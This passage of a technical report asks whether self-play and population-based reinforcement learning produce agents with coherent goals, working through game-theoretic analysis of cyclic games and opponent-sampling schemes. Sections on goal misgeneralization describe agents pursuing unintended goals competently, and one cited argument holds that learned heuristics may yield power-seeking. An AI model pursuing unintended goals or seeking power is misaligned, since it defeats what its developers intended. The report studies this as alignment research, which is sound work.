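# Whether agents trained against shifting opponents acquire coherent goals

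## What is training against shifting opponents, and what would count as a goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward next time. In many of the best-known applications, the program faces an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that surpassed human expertise at Go, chess, poker and some video games after practising against copies of themselves. The rule that decides who wins stays the same throughout such training, but what it takes to win changes because the opponents are also learning. So it isn't obvious whether the training produces a program that in some sense has winning as its goal, one that can beat a particular set of opponents, or one that has learned a collection of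 separate tactics.

### A frozen opponent

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates most of the vocabulary. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here it consists of three probabilities, one for each move, though in serious applications it is usually a neural network. The payoff is what a player gets at the end of a round, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

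Against an opponent fixed at 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, a learner that always plays paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round on average. Always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors earns −0.4. Paper is the best response, meaning that no other policy earns more against this opponent. The learner's problem doesn't depend on having an opponent, since a slot machine with three levers and the same average payouts would pose the same problem.

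This carries over to games with many moves. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) take each situation and each action of the learner, and average what happens next over the frozen opponent's possible actions, weighted by their probability. They average the reward the same way. The result is an ordinary single-agent problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), single-agent methods suffice as long as the opponents are not learning, but the methods' guarantees no longer hold once the opponents learn.

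Training against a frozen opponent has a precise objective, which is to maximize expected payoff against that opponent. This is narrower than winning in general. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is optimal against an opponent that always plays rock, but it would lose every round to one that always plays scissors.

### An opponent that learns

Now let the other side change. Write $u(\pi, o)$ for the expected payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $o$, and $D_t(o)$ for the probability that the learner meets $o$ at time $t$ of training. $D_t$ is the opponent distribution. The training objective, the quantity that an update step tries to raise, is

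$$J_t(\pi) = \sum_o D_t(o)\, u(\pi, o).$$

The win rule sits inside $u$, which has no $t$ in it. All the change comes from $D_t$. Suppose the only opponent at time 1 plays rock, has learned to play paper by time 2, and has moved on to scissors by time 3. The always-paper policy scores 1, then 0, then −1. Neither the policy nor the rules have changed, and it has gone from the best possible score to the worst. Each update raises $J_t$ for the current $t$, and nothing in the formula promises that a long run of such updates raises any one fixed quantity. (Much depends on whether the game is transitive, so that results follow from one strength rating per player, or cyclic like this one.)

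In self-play, $D_t$ comes from the policy itself, which trains against its current self or earlier copies. According to *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with the best version of itself so far. Rho and colleagues keep a pool of saved copies, pick the newest with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and split the remaining probability evenly among the older ones. If the pool holds a rock player, a paper player and a newest copy that plays scissors, and the newest gets 0.6, the learner in effect faces one opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and each other move 20%, which is the frozen opponent again with the moves relabelled. The objective in this scheme changes in jumps, and between jumps the learner faces an ordinary fixed problem.

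Population-based training develops many policies together, each meeting others in the population, with selection or copying among them. In *Sample Factory* (2020), eight agents learned to fight one another in a 3D game. Every five million frames, the training program randomly altered the settings of the bottom 70%, including the weights on different parts of the reward. If an agent won less than half as often as the best one, the program overwrote it with a copy of the best. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), agents played capture-the-flag in the shooter Quake III, and each learned its own internal reward signal to supplement the sparse reward from winning. The rule that scores the matches stays fixed in such training, but the reward used to update an agent can differ between agents and drift over time.

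Two learners could in principle stop adapting to each other at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives its expected return as 0. Against a uniform opponent, every reply earns (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so a learner's objective is flat and it has no incentive to play uniformly itself.

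### Three questions that run together

The training objective, the finished policy's abilities, and any goals the policy pursues are different things. Training a program to win does not guarantee that it will become good at winning, and even a program that is good at winning may not be trying to win.

*Sample Factory* trained one population of agents through self-play and other agents against scripted bots in the same game. In 100 matches between the best agent of each kind, the bot-trained agent won 3, drew 19 and lost 78. The paper attributes this result to overfitting to a single type of opponent. The comparison covers only one pair of agents, but the gap in skill is large and arose without any change to the game.

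An agent can also be skilled at a task without pursuing the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it crosses an obstacle-filled level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had never been trained to choose between them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently outside its training conditions from one that competently advances an unintended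 goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) discuss an example closer to our subject because it involves a second actor. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When they turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck, which shows a missing skill but is little evidence about its goals. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it all the way round, despite accumulating negative reward that it could observe. This shows that "visit the spheres correctly" was never the best description of what the agent was doing.

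This report uses a deliberately thin definition of a goal. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the policy performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. They don't require the policy to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. To make the definition useful for prediction, we also require that a goal be an outcome the policy brings about across varied circumstances, so that we can use it to predict what the policy will do in new ones. Philosophers' definitions require more than this, or sometimes less.

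### Three candidate answers

A policy trained against shifting opponents might have the goal of winning in general, against any opponent. It might instead aim to beat the opponents it met in training, so that its goal, or perhaps only its competence, extends only to opponents like those. Or it might have learned a mix of heuristics, responses that serve no single goal outside training conditions.

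"Winning in general" can mean a high average payoff over a stated set of opponents or a good worst case, and the best policy can differ between the two. For example, if the set consists of a pure rock player and the 60/20/20 player from before, always playing paper averages 0.7 against them, but its worst case over all possible opponents is −1. Uniform play earns 0 against everybody, so it is worse on average but better in the worst case. In two-player zero-sum games, the worst-case reading leads to equilibrium policies, which *Student of Games* (2021) describes as playing "perfect defence".

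In poker, getting the best worst-case result and winning the most from a particular opponent can be very different goals. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) compares nine equilibrium policies for Kuhn poker, a toy version with three cards. All nine have the same worst case, a loss of about 1/18 of a chip per hand, but they earn different amounts against a fixed opponent that folds too often. In the experiments of *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), equilibrium play won nothing from one flawed opponent. A method that adapted during play won more from a very weak opponent but lost money to one already close to equilibrium. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) treats expected utility and the maximin (the best guaranteed result) as separate objectives, and leaves open whether a guarantee proved for the maximin has a counterpart for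 expected utility.

Both readings are awkward. Average performance is undefined until someone specifies the set of opponents, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that head-to-head results depend strongly on who is in the pool. Worst-case performance doesn't require choosing a set, but in rock-paper-scissors, picking moves with a fair die achieves the best possible worst case, and few people would say that the die is trying to win.

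The mix-of-heuristics candidate comes up in debates about advanced AI as an objection to the picture of a rational goal maximizer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) puts it as behaviour that emerges from "competing, contextually activated heuristics", and replies that training selects heuristics for their usefulness to goals, so the resulting behaviour may well include dangerous instrumental moves such as seeking power. If that's right, a bundle of heuristics can still act in some respects like a goal-seeker, and the border between this candidate and the other two may be a matter of degree. In any case all three predict the same thing on home ground, namely wins against the training opponents. They come apart elsewhere:

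| Candidate | Unfamiliar opponent | Won position | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning in general | Good results continue, on average or as a guaranteed minimum | Keeps the win safe against every reply; the margin doesn't matter | Switches to whatever wins now |
| Beating the opponents met | Good results only as far as the newcomer resembles earlier opponents | Keeps the win safe against replies those opponents made; may leave others open | Switches when facing familiar opponents; unreliable against others |
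| Mix of heuristics | Fine where a learned response happens to fit, blunders where none does | Carries on with habitual moves, including useless or risky ones | Old responses persist whether or not they pay |

None of these tests is conclusive. An agent may have the goal of winning and still lose to an unfamiliar opponent because it lacks skill, as a beginner at chess does. A loss becomes evidence against that goal when the agent clearly has the skill the situation requires but uses it for something else, as the sphere-visiting agent did.

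When an agent is already winning, a move that throws away the win is better evidence about its goals than one that only shrinks its lead. In *SAI* (2019), two strong amateurs examined 20 wins by SAI, a Go program that can aim for a high score, and 20 by the very strong program Leela Zero. They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. We'd expect suboptimal moves from a policy that is ahead and aims only to win, because winning by half a point is as good as winning by fifty. But we'd also expect them from a policy that never had to play precisely once it was ahead. A gridworld experiment by Shah and colleagues has the same structure as a won game. Its agents collect apples, and also shields against monsters. Some trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. Destroying all the monsters took these agents outside the conditions they had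 trained in, and they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

Changing a rule is a fair test only if the policy can perceive the change, because otherwise having a goal could not affect how it responds. The table also omits the case where a policy skilfully pursues something that used to accompany winning, as the CoinRun agent pursued the right-hand end of the level. Such a policy would still have a goal, though a different one from winning.

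### What "coherent" adds

A policy might play paper against rock players, scissors against paper players and rock against scissors players. One goal, winning, explains all three choices. We could also say that a policy that always plays paper aims to beat rock players, draw with paper players and lose to scissors players, but this fits the results only because we've redefined the goal for each opponent. We could do the same for any policy, and it wouldn't help us predict what the policy will do against the next opponent. A policy's goal is coherent only if the same goal accounts for its behaviour across opponents, including opponents we didn't use to work out the goal.

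Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a requirement of this kind. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them first one shape and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two of 24 objects, which gives 276 possible pairs. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training. Brown and Young tested whether a single score per object could predict all these choices, with the probability of choosing A over B given by $\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Such scores cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often for 89.73% of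 the remaining pairs.

For games, the things to score would be outcomes such as winning, drawing or keeping material. Circular preferences among these outcomes would count against a policy's coherence. Policies can also beat one another in a circle, but that is a fact about the game, and a policy in such a circle can still have a perfectly coherent goal.

Brown and Young also found that values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Their agents had no opponents, and their objective changed at most once. Rho and colleagues trained their agents for 70,000 updates and redrew the opponents every 200 updates, or about 350 times.

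## Does self-play improve any single quantity?

The learner's objective changes each time its opponents change. Whether training on hundreds of such objectives improves any single quantity depends on the game, and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to work out when it does. The paper treats a game as a function $\phi(v, w)$ that takes two agents and returns a number, which is positive if $v$ tends to win, negative if $w$ does, and zero if they are even. One choice of $\phi$ is $v$'s probability of winning minus one half. An agent here is a whole policy, such as a neural network with a particular set of weights. The function is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the agents flips the sign, so $\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$.

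Fixing the opponent $w$ defines a training objective, so a game contains one objective for every possible opponent. In the simplest form of self-play, $w$ is always the learner's current policy.

### Games with one rating

Suppose each agent has a rating $f$, and agent $v$'s payoff against agent $w$ is the difference in their ratings, $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive. The opponent's rating shifts the learner's score but doesn't affect which policy scores best. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the payoff fastest, is $\nabla f(v)$ whoever the opponent is. A policy that beats its predecessor has a higher rating, so it also does better than its predecessor against every other opponent. Self-play therefore increases $f$, and so does training against any fixed opponent.

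Real results can't keep growing with the gap in skill, because a win rate can't exceed 100%. The Elo model, which underlies chess ratings, sets the probability that $v$ beats $w$ to $\sigma(f(v) - f(w))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Balduzzi and colleagues call games of this kind monotonic. The gradient is now $\sigma'(f(v) - f(w))\,\nabla f(v)$. It still points the same way against every opponent, but its length depends on the gap in ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The slope of $\sigma$ at that lead is about a third of its value between equal players, and at a 1,200-point lead it is about 1/250 of that value. A learner that trains against a fixed beginner soon wins nearly every game and then learns almost nothing more. Self-play keeps the gap near zero, where the slope is steepest.

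### Splitting a game in two

In a cyclic game, each agent's payoffs average to zero over all opponents, so an agent that beats some opponents loses to others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this form is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. If $f(v)$ is $v$'s average payoff over all opponents, the transitive part of $v$'s payoff against $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$, and the rest is the cyclic part. The rest is cyclic because it averages to zero for every agent, since $v$'s payoffs average to $f(v)$ and $f$ averages to zero, as the two payoffs from each pair of agents cancel.

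The averages depend on how common each agent is. If rock, paper and scissors players are equally common, all three have an average of 0 and the game is purely cyclic. If 60% of players choose rock and 20% each of the others, the averages are 0, 0.4 and −0.4, as before, and the game splits like this:

| Pairing | Payoff to the winner | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper beats rock | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
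| Rock beats scissors | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Scissors beats paper | 1 | −0.8 | 1.8 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes, averaged over pairs of players, add up to that of the whole game. (This requires the ordinary inner product, which multiplies two games' payoffs pair by pair and then averages. The version printed in the paper's appendix is zero for any two antisymmetric functions.) By this measure the 60/20/20 game is about 23% transitive, though its rules are those of rock-paper-scissors. The rating $f$ is "winning in general" defined as an average over opponents, so it changes when the set of opponents does.

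A game can also have a cyclic part without any players beating each other in a circle. Zhang and colleagues use a looser definition, on which a game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that are transitive in this sense but don't fit Elo's model. For example, suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best head to head. But if we subtract one half from each win probability and average over the three players, player 1 gets about 0.03 and player 2 gets about 0.13. So even without a circle, a learner that moved from player 2's policy to player 1's would beat its previous version but lower its average.

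### Round the disc

Balduzzi and colleagues use a game with two numbers per agent to show self-play failing completely. Each agent is a point in a disc, $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and the payoff is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

For two agents on the unit circle, at angles $a$ and $b$, this equals $\sin(b - a)$. An agent therefore beats everyone up to 180 degrees anticlockwise of it and loses to everyone up to 180 degrees clockwise. Now let each new agent sit 10 degrees clockwise of the last:

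| Steps taken | Payoff against predecessor | Payoff against first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.17 | −0.87 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Each step improves on the one before, but after 36 steps the learner is back where it began. Larger steps don't help. The best response to an agent on the circle is a quarter turn clockwise from it, so a learner that always found the best response would return to its starting point in four steps.

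During the first nine steps, a researcher who tested each new agent against the first would see steady progress. Comparing all the agents with one another wouldn't reveal the problem that early either. Bertrand and colleagues show that a set of agents in the disc game contains no cycles of wins if the centre lies outside their convex hull (the shape a rubber band would make around them), and is fully cyclic if the centre lies inside it. The first 18 agents span 170 degrees and form a perfect ranking, but the first 20 span 190 degrees and form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that appears to be dominated may always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

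Bertrand and colleagues show that any table of win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can be converted to log-odds and written as a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive.

### Is there a hidden objective?

Perhaps the learner in the disc game is still climbing something less obvious than a rating. Calculus can test this. With $w$ frozen, the gradient of the payoff with respect to $v$ is $(w_2, -w_1)$, a constant direction, and the learner climbs an ordinary slope. In self-play $w$ is the learner's own position, so the update at each point is

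$$F(v) = (v_2, -v_1).$$

At the point (1, 0) this gives (0, −1), which is clockwise. If $F$ were the gradient of some function $L(v)$, then differentiating its first component by $v_2$ and its second by $v_1$ would give the same answer, since the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The difference between the two is the curl:

$$\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial v_1} - \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial v_2} = -1 - 1 = -2.$$

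The curl of $F$ isn't zero, so no function $L$ has $F$ as its gradient. Following the learner once round the unit circle also shows this. The learner moves along $F$ the whole way, so $L$ would rise by $2\pi$, but $L$ must have its original value when the learner returns to its starting point. In a transitive game, by contrast, the self-play update is $\nabla f$, and its curl is zero everywhere.

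A non-zero curl shows that the updates aren't gradient ascent on any function, but some quantity can still improve. If we add a weak pull towards the centre, making the update $(v_2 - 0.1v_1,\, -v_1 - 0.1v_2)$, the curl is still −2, but the learner spirals inwards and gets steadily closer to the centre. In the original disc game, no function can keep rising along the learner's path, because the path returns to where it started.

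This argument assumes infinitely small steps. A gradient step of finite size $\eta$ multiplies the learner's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, so a program running this update would spiral outwards until it reached the edge of the disc. Distance from the centre is a poor measure of skill, though, because moving outwards increases an agent's margins of defeat as well as its margins of victory.

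### The average settles while the policy circles

The centre of the disc is an unbeatable agent because it ties with every other agent. Self-play on the circle never gets closer to the centre, but the average of the learner's positions over a full lap is exactly the centre. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a related result for a large family of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games. Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far. It plays the mixture of actions that maximizes this total minus a penalty that discourages putting everything on one action.

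A player's regret is the extra payoff per unit of time that the best fixed mixture in hindsight would have earned. When learning runs in continuous time, player $i$'s regret after time $t$ is at most $\Omega_i / t$, whatever the opponent does, where $\Omega_i$ is a constant that depends on the penalty. For rock-paper-scissors with the most common penalty, $\Omega_i$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

Low regret on both sides forces the averages towards equilibrium. Write $u$ for player 1's payoff and $\bar{x}_1$, $\bar{x}_2$ for the two players' time-averaged mixtures. Player 1's regret is $\max_p u(p, \bar{x}_2)$ minus what player 1 actually earned, and player 2's is what player 1 actually earned minus $\min_q u(\bar{x}_1, q)$. When we add them, the actual earnings cancel:

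$$\max_p u(p, \bar{x}_2) - \min_q u(\bar{x}_1, q) \le \frac{\Omega_1 + \Omega_2}{t}.$$

The left-hand side is the total that best-responding opponents could gain against the two averages, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example it is at most $2.2/t$. This kind of learning therefore drives a single quantity towards its best value, but that quantity measures the average of the whole history, and the current policies may be no better than they were at the start.

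If some equilibrium uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, the current mixtures return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost any starting point. The proof first shows that the dynamics preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between the running totals, can change shape but can't shrink to a point. It then shows that a certain measure of the players' combined distance from equilibrium never changes, because when one player gets closer, the other gets farther away by the same amount. In rock-paper-scissors with the penalty above, the product of all six probabilities, three per player, therefore stays constant. This product is highest at equilibrium, where it equals 1/729, so players who start with a lower product never reach equilibrium.

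In games where equilibrium play leaves some actions unused, the distance falls while the players abandon those actions, and then they circle among the rest. The current policies settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always takes one action.

These theorems concern continuous time and explicit tables of probabilities, so they don't carry over directly to neural networks trained in finite steps. But they do show that a convergence guarantee for self-play may apply to something other than the final network. To play the average policy, we would have to store old versions of the network and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

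### How cyclic are real games?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, measured how much circling occurs at different levels of skill. For each of eight small board games, they generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far each program looked ahead and which random moves it made. They included programs that tried to lose, and evaluated every pairing.

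To separate skill from circling, they computed the equilibrium mixture over all the agents and put every agent with positive probability into a top cluster. They removed this cluster and repeated the procedure on the remaining agents until none were left. The position of an agent's cluster measures its skill, and the cluster's size measures the amount of circling at that level. In a transitive game every cluster has one member, while rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three.

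In the board games, which included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both ends, giving the shape of a spinning top. Even in 3×3 Go the strongest clusters had more than one member, which Czarnecki and colleagues attributed to the game's symmetries. A ninth dataset had a similar shape. It consisted of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map.

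They also simulated training on these tables of results. A population began with the weakest agents, and at each step the weakest available agent that beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations cycled in every real game, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost all of them. No population size was enough in the disc game, but a population of one, which amounts to plain self-play, was enough in a game that followed Elo's model exactly. The simulation is deliberately pessimistic because it always picks the weakest improvement. Still, it suggests that a self-play learner starting from nothing has to get through the wide part of the top, and that one with built-in search or a start from human games may begin above it.

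Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next. In their construction, each player first places stones in its own half of the board to spell out an identification number. The two numbers determine who should win, and both players then play to produce that result. Nobody would play like this, so the proof is little guide to what happens in training, but it does show that Go is not transitive over all possible policies.

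*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) drew on over a billion online games between humans and found the most cycling at ratings between 1300 and 1700, with less at higher and lower ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The chess study treats everyone in a band of ratings as one strategy, which hides differences in style. Where two bands never played each other, it fills in the result that the Elo model predicts. That model allows no cycles, so the method may partly explain why the study found less cycling at the extremes, where games are probably scarcest.

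For strong play in chess and Go, then, self-play plausibly comes close to raising a single rating. The evidence is indirect, because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled Go only on tiny boards and Sanjaya and colleagues sampled only human players. Neither sample would include an odd strategy that loses to most players but beats one strong program. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm rewarded only for beating certain opponents may find policies that are weak in general. They also mention exploits that human players found against OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

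The 64 fixed policies of Kuhn poker, by contrast, formed a shape like that of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players secretly divide troops between battlefields. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as skill rises because the best play mixes more and more options. In such a game, self-play can keep cycling among the most skilled policies, where the average policy is the one worth using.

StarCraft is harder to classify. Bertrand and colleagues cite AlphaStar's developers, who found self-play "more forgetful" there and had agents play against all previous players to avoid cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that their data show the geometry of AlphaStar's training and not necessarily that of StarCraft, so the spinning-top shape may not mean that such trouble fades with skill in the game itself. The early agents at the narrow bottom, for instance, look as though they were built to lose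 because all the later agents had trained to beat them.

### The payoff rule as a fixed objective

One might object that the objective is fixed, because throughout training the learner is optimized for the same reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The payoff rule is fixed, but it scores pairs of agents, so we can use it to judge whether a single policy has improved only after deciding how to handle the opponent. We could name one opponent, average over a stated population, or take the worst case over all opponents. Each choice gives a fixed function of a single policy, and these functions all rank policies the same way in a transitive game but not in the disc game. If opponents are spread evenly over the disc, every agent's average payoff is 0. An agent's worst-case payoff is minus its distance from the centre, so it is −1 everywhere on the unit circle. A lap of the circle therefore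 improves neither, and a learner that takes finite steps drifts outward, which makes its worst case worse.

The payoff rule by itself ranks match outcomes, with a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. A policy could have the goal of reaching higher-ranked outcomes even if training never moved it up any fixed ranking of policies.

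## What does each way of choosing opponents make a policy good at?

The payoff rule can score a policy only against an opponent, and training schemes differ mainly in how they choose that opponent. Zhang and colleagues describe most of these schemes as one loop. The training program keeps a population of policies, trains a new policy against opponents drawn from it, adds the result to the population, and recalculates the opponent distribution $D_t$, which gives the probabilities for the next draw. $D_t$ determines what the learner practises for. It also determines whether a convergence proof applies to the last policy, the average of all past policies, or a mixture that picks one policy at random for each game.

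### The latest self

The simplest scheme always chooses the current policy $\pi_t$ as the opponent, so the objective is $J_t(\pi) = u(\pi, \pi_t)$. Training returns the last policy. If the game has a rating, training raises the policy's rating; otherwise, the policy may cycle forever. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* cites a proof that the last policy converges in strictly convex-concave games, where each player's payoff curves downwards as that player varies its own policy. Rock-paper-scissors isn't such a game, because each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities.

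A common variant trains against the best agent so far, and a new agent must beat that agent to replace it. In rock-paper-scissors this requirement makes no difference, since paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors.

### The whole past

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, gives every past policy the same probability. With $n$ policies in the pool, the objective is

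$$J_t(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(\pi, \pi_i).$$

Suppose the pool starts with one policy that always plays rock. In each round we work out what each move earns on average against the pool, and add a policy that always plays the best one. If two moves tie, we choose the one we didn't add last time.

| Pool | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
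| Rock, paper | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| Rock, paper, paper | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, paper, scissors | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Scissors |

With this tie rule, the best reply to a pool of $n$ policies always earns exactly $1/n$. Each added copy of the current best reply ties with that reply, so the reply's total over the pool stays at 1. The total for the move that beats it rises by 1 per copy until it catches up and that move becomes the best reply. The pool therefore gets closer and closer to the unbeatable mixture of one third of each move. But every policy in the pool, including the newest, plays a single move and loses every round to the move that beats it. Deploying only the newest policy would therefore give none of the protection that the theorem guarantees for the average.

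Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, deals with this by training two networks. One learns a best response to the opponents' average behaviour. The other learns to imitate the first's behaviour throughout training, so it approximates the average policy and is the one to deploy. This second network is an odd case for the question of goals, because it plays close to equilibrium but was trained only to copy accurately and was never rewarded for winning.

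### The hardest opponents

Playing the whole past wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats. For AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritized fictitious self-play. A learner $A$ meets a frozen opponent $B$ from the pool with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])},$$

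where the sum runs over everyone in the pool. The usual weighting function is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, and a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest opponents. An alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about the learner's own strength, which helps a learner that loses too often to learn much. If the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it meets them this often:

| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% | Opponent beaten 50% | Opponent beaten 10% |
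|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Equal weighting rewards a good average, so a learner can score well while ignoring one strong but rare counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues describe the $(1-x)^p$ weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing worst-case performance. This is an interpretation, not a convergence theorem, and the worst case covers only the opponents in the pool.

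The last policy can still cycle through strategies. One example is a frozen pool of one rock, one paper and one scissors player, with a draw counted as half a win and $p = 2$. A learner that always plays paper then meets the scissors player 80% of the time and the paper player 20%, so its best response is rock. The same calculation leads from rock to scissors, and from scissors back to paper.

In a cut-down version of AlphaStar's training, the choice of opponents affected both how strong the agents became and how much they forgot. Against a set of test agents, plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, fictitious self-play 1143, and prioritized fictitious self-play 1273. An even mix of plain and prioritized fictitious self-play reached 1540. But plain self-play forgot the most. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with about 70% for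 each of the other three.

### An equilibrium of the pool

The double oracle method, from 2003, calculates a Nash equilibrium among the policies found so far and uses it as the opponent distribution. If $p_t(i)$ is the weight on policy $i$ in that equilibrium, the objective is $J_t(\pi) = \sum_i p_t(i)\,u(\pi, \pi_i)$.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the equilibrium is to play rock, and the method adds the best response, paper. The equilibrium is now to always play paper, so the method adds scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no policy beats that on average. The method stops there, after two additions, with the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches.

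Meeting the stopping rule proves that no policy beats the mixture, because the rule requires that even the best response gains nothing against it. This proof fails with neural networks, because reinforcement learning may not find a winning response even when one exists.

Policy-space response oracles, a framework from 2017, generalize this method by allowing any choice of mixture. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the equilibrium version reduces to ordinary self-play in a transitive game, and they describe how it can stop too early. In the disc game, three weak agents near the centre that beat each other in a circle already have an unbeatable mixture, so the pool stops growing. Three agents further out would also have an unbeatable mixture, but they would win by more against an opponent that always played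 the same way.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose the rectified Nash response to keep the pool growing. Each agent with positive weight in the equilibrium trains only against the agents that it beats or ties with, in proportion to their weights. A rock player, for example, trains against scissors and other rock players, but never against paper. This keeps the players distinct, because training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and training each player against the one that beats it would make all three more alike.

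They tested the schemes on Colonel Blotto and a related game with continuous choices, Differentiable Lotto. To compare two populations, they let each side play its best mixture of its own members. The rectified version beat the others in both games, and self-play did worst when only its last agent counted. When they counted every agent from self-play, self-play narrowed the gap in Lotto and slightly outperformed both the equal-weight and the equilibrium versions in Blotto. So at least in Blotto, much of what self-play had learned was in agents it would normally have discarded.

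A mixture's guarantee holds for someone who secretly draws a new member for every game. If we deploy a single member, an opponent who works out which one it is may be able to beat it every time. We also shouldn't infer a member's goal from the mixture's results. In this report, a goal has to predict what a particular policy does, and a mixture can hold its own against everyone even if each of its members is a specialist. Under the rectified scheme, the members are specialists by design, and their training doesn't reward them for doing well against opponents that beat them.

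### Getting the last policy to settle

Researchers usually want to deploy one network, so several methods are designed to make the last policy itself converge. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* trains several pairs of agents at once and matches each agent with the opponent in the group that is currently hardest for it. Its proof covers the last policy but relies on assumptions that, according to the paper, may not hold for neural networks.

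A more common approach penalizes the learner for moving away from a reference policy $\rho_t$. In the basic form, the objective becomes

$$J_t(\pi) = u(\pi, \pi_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho_t),$$

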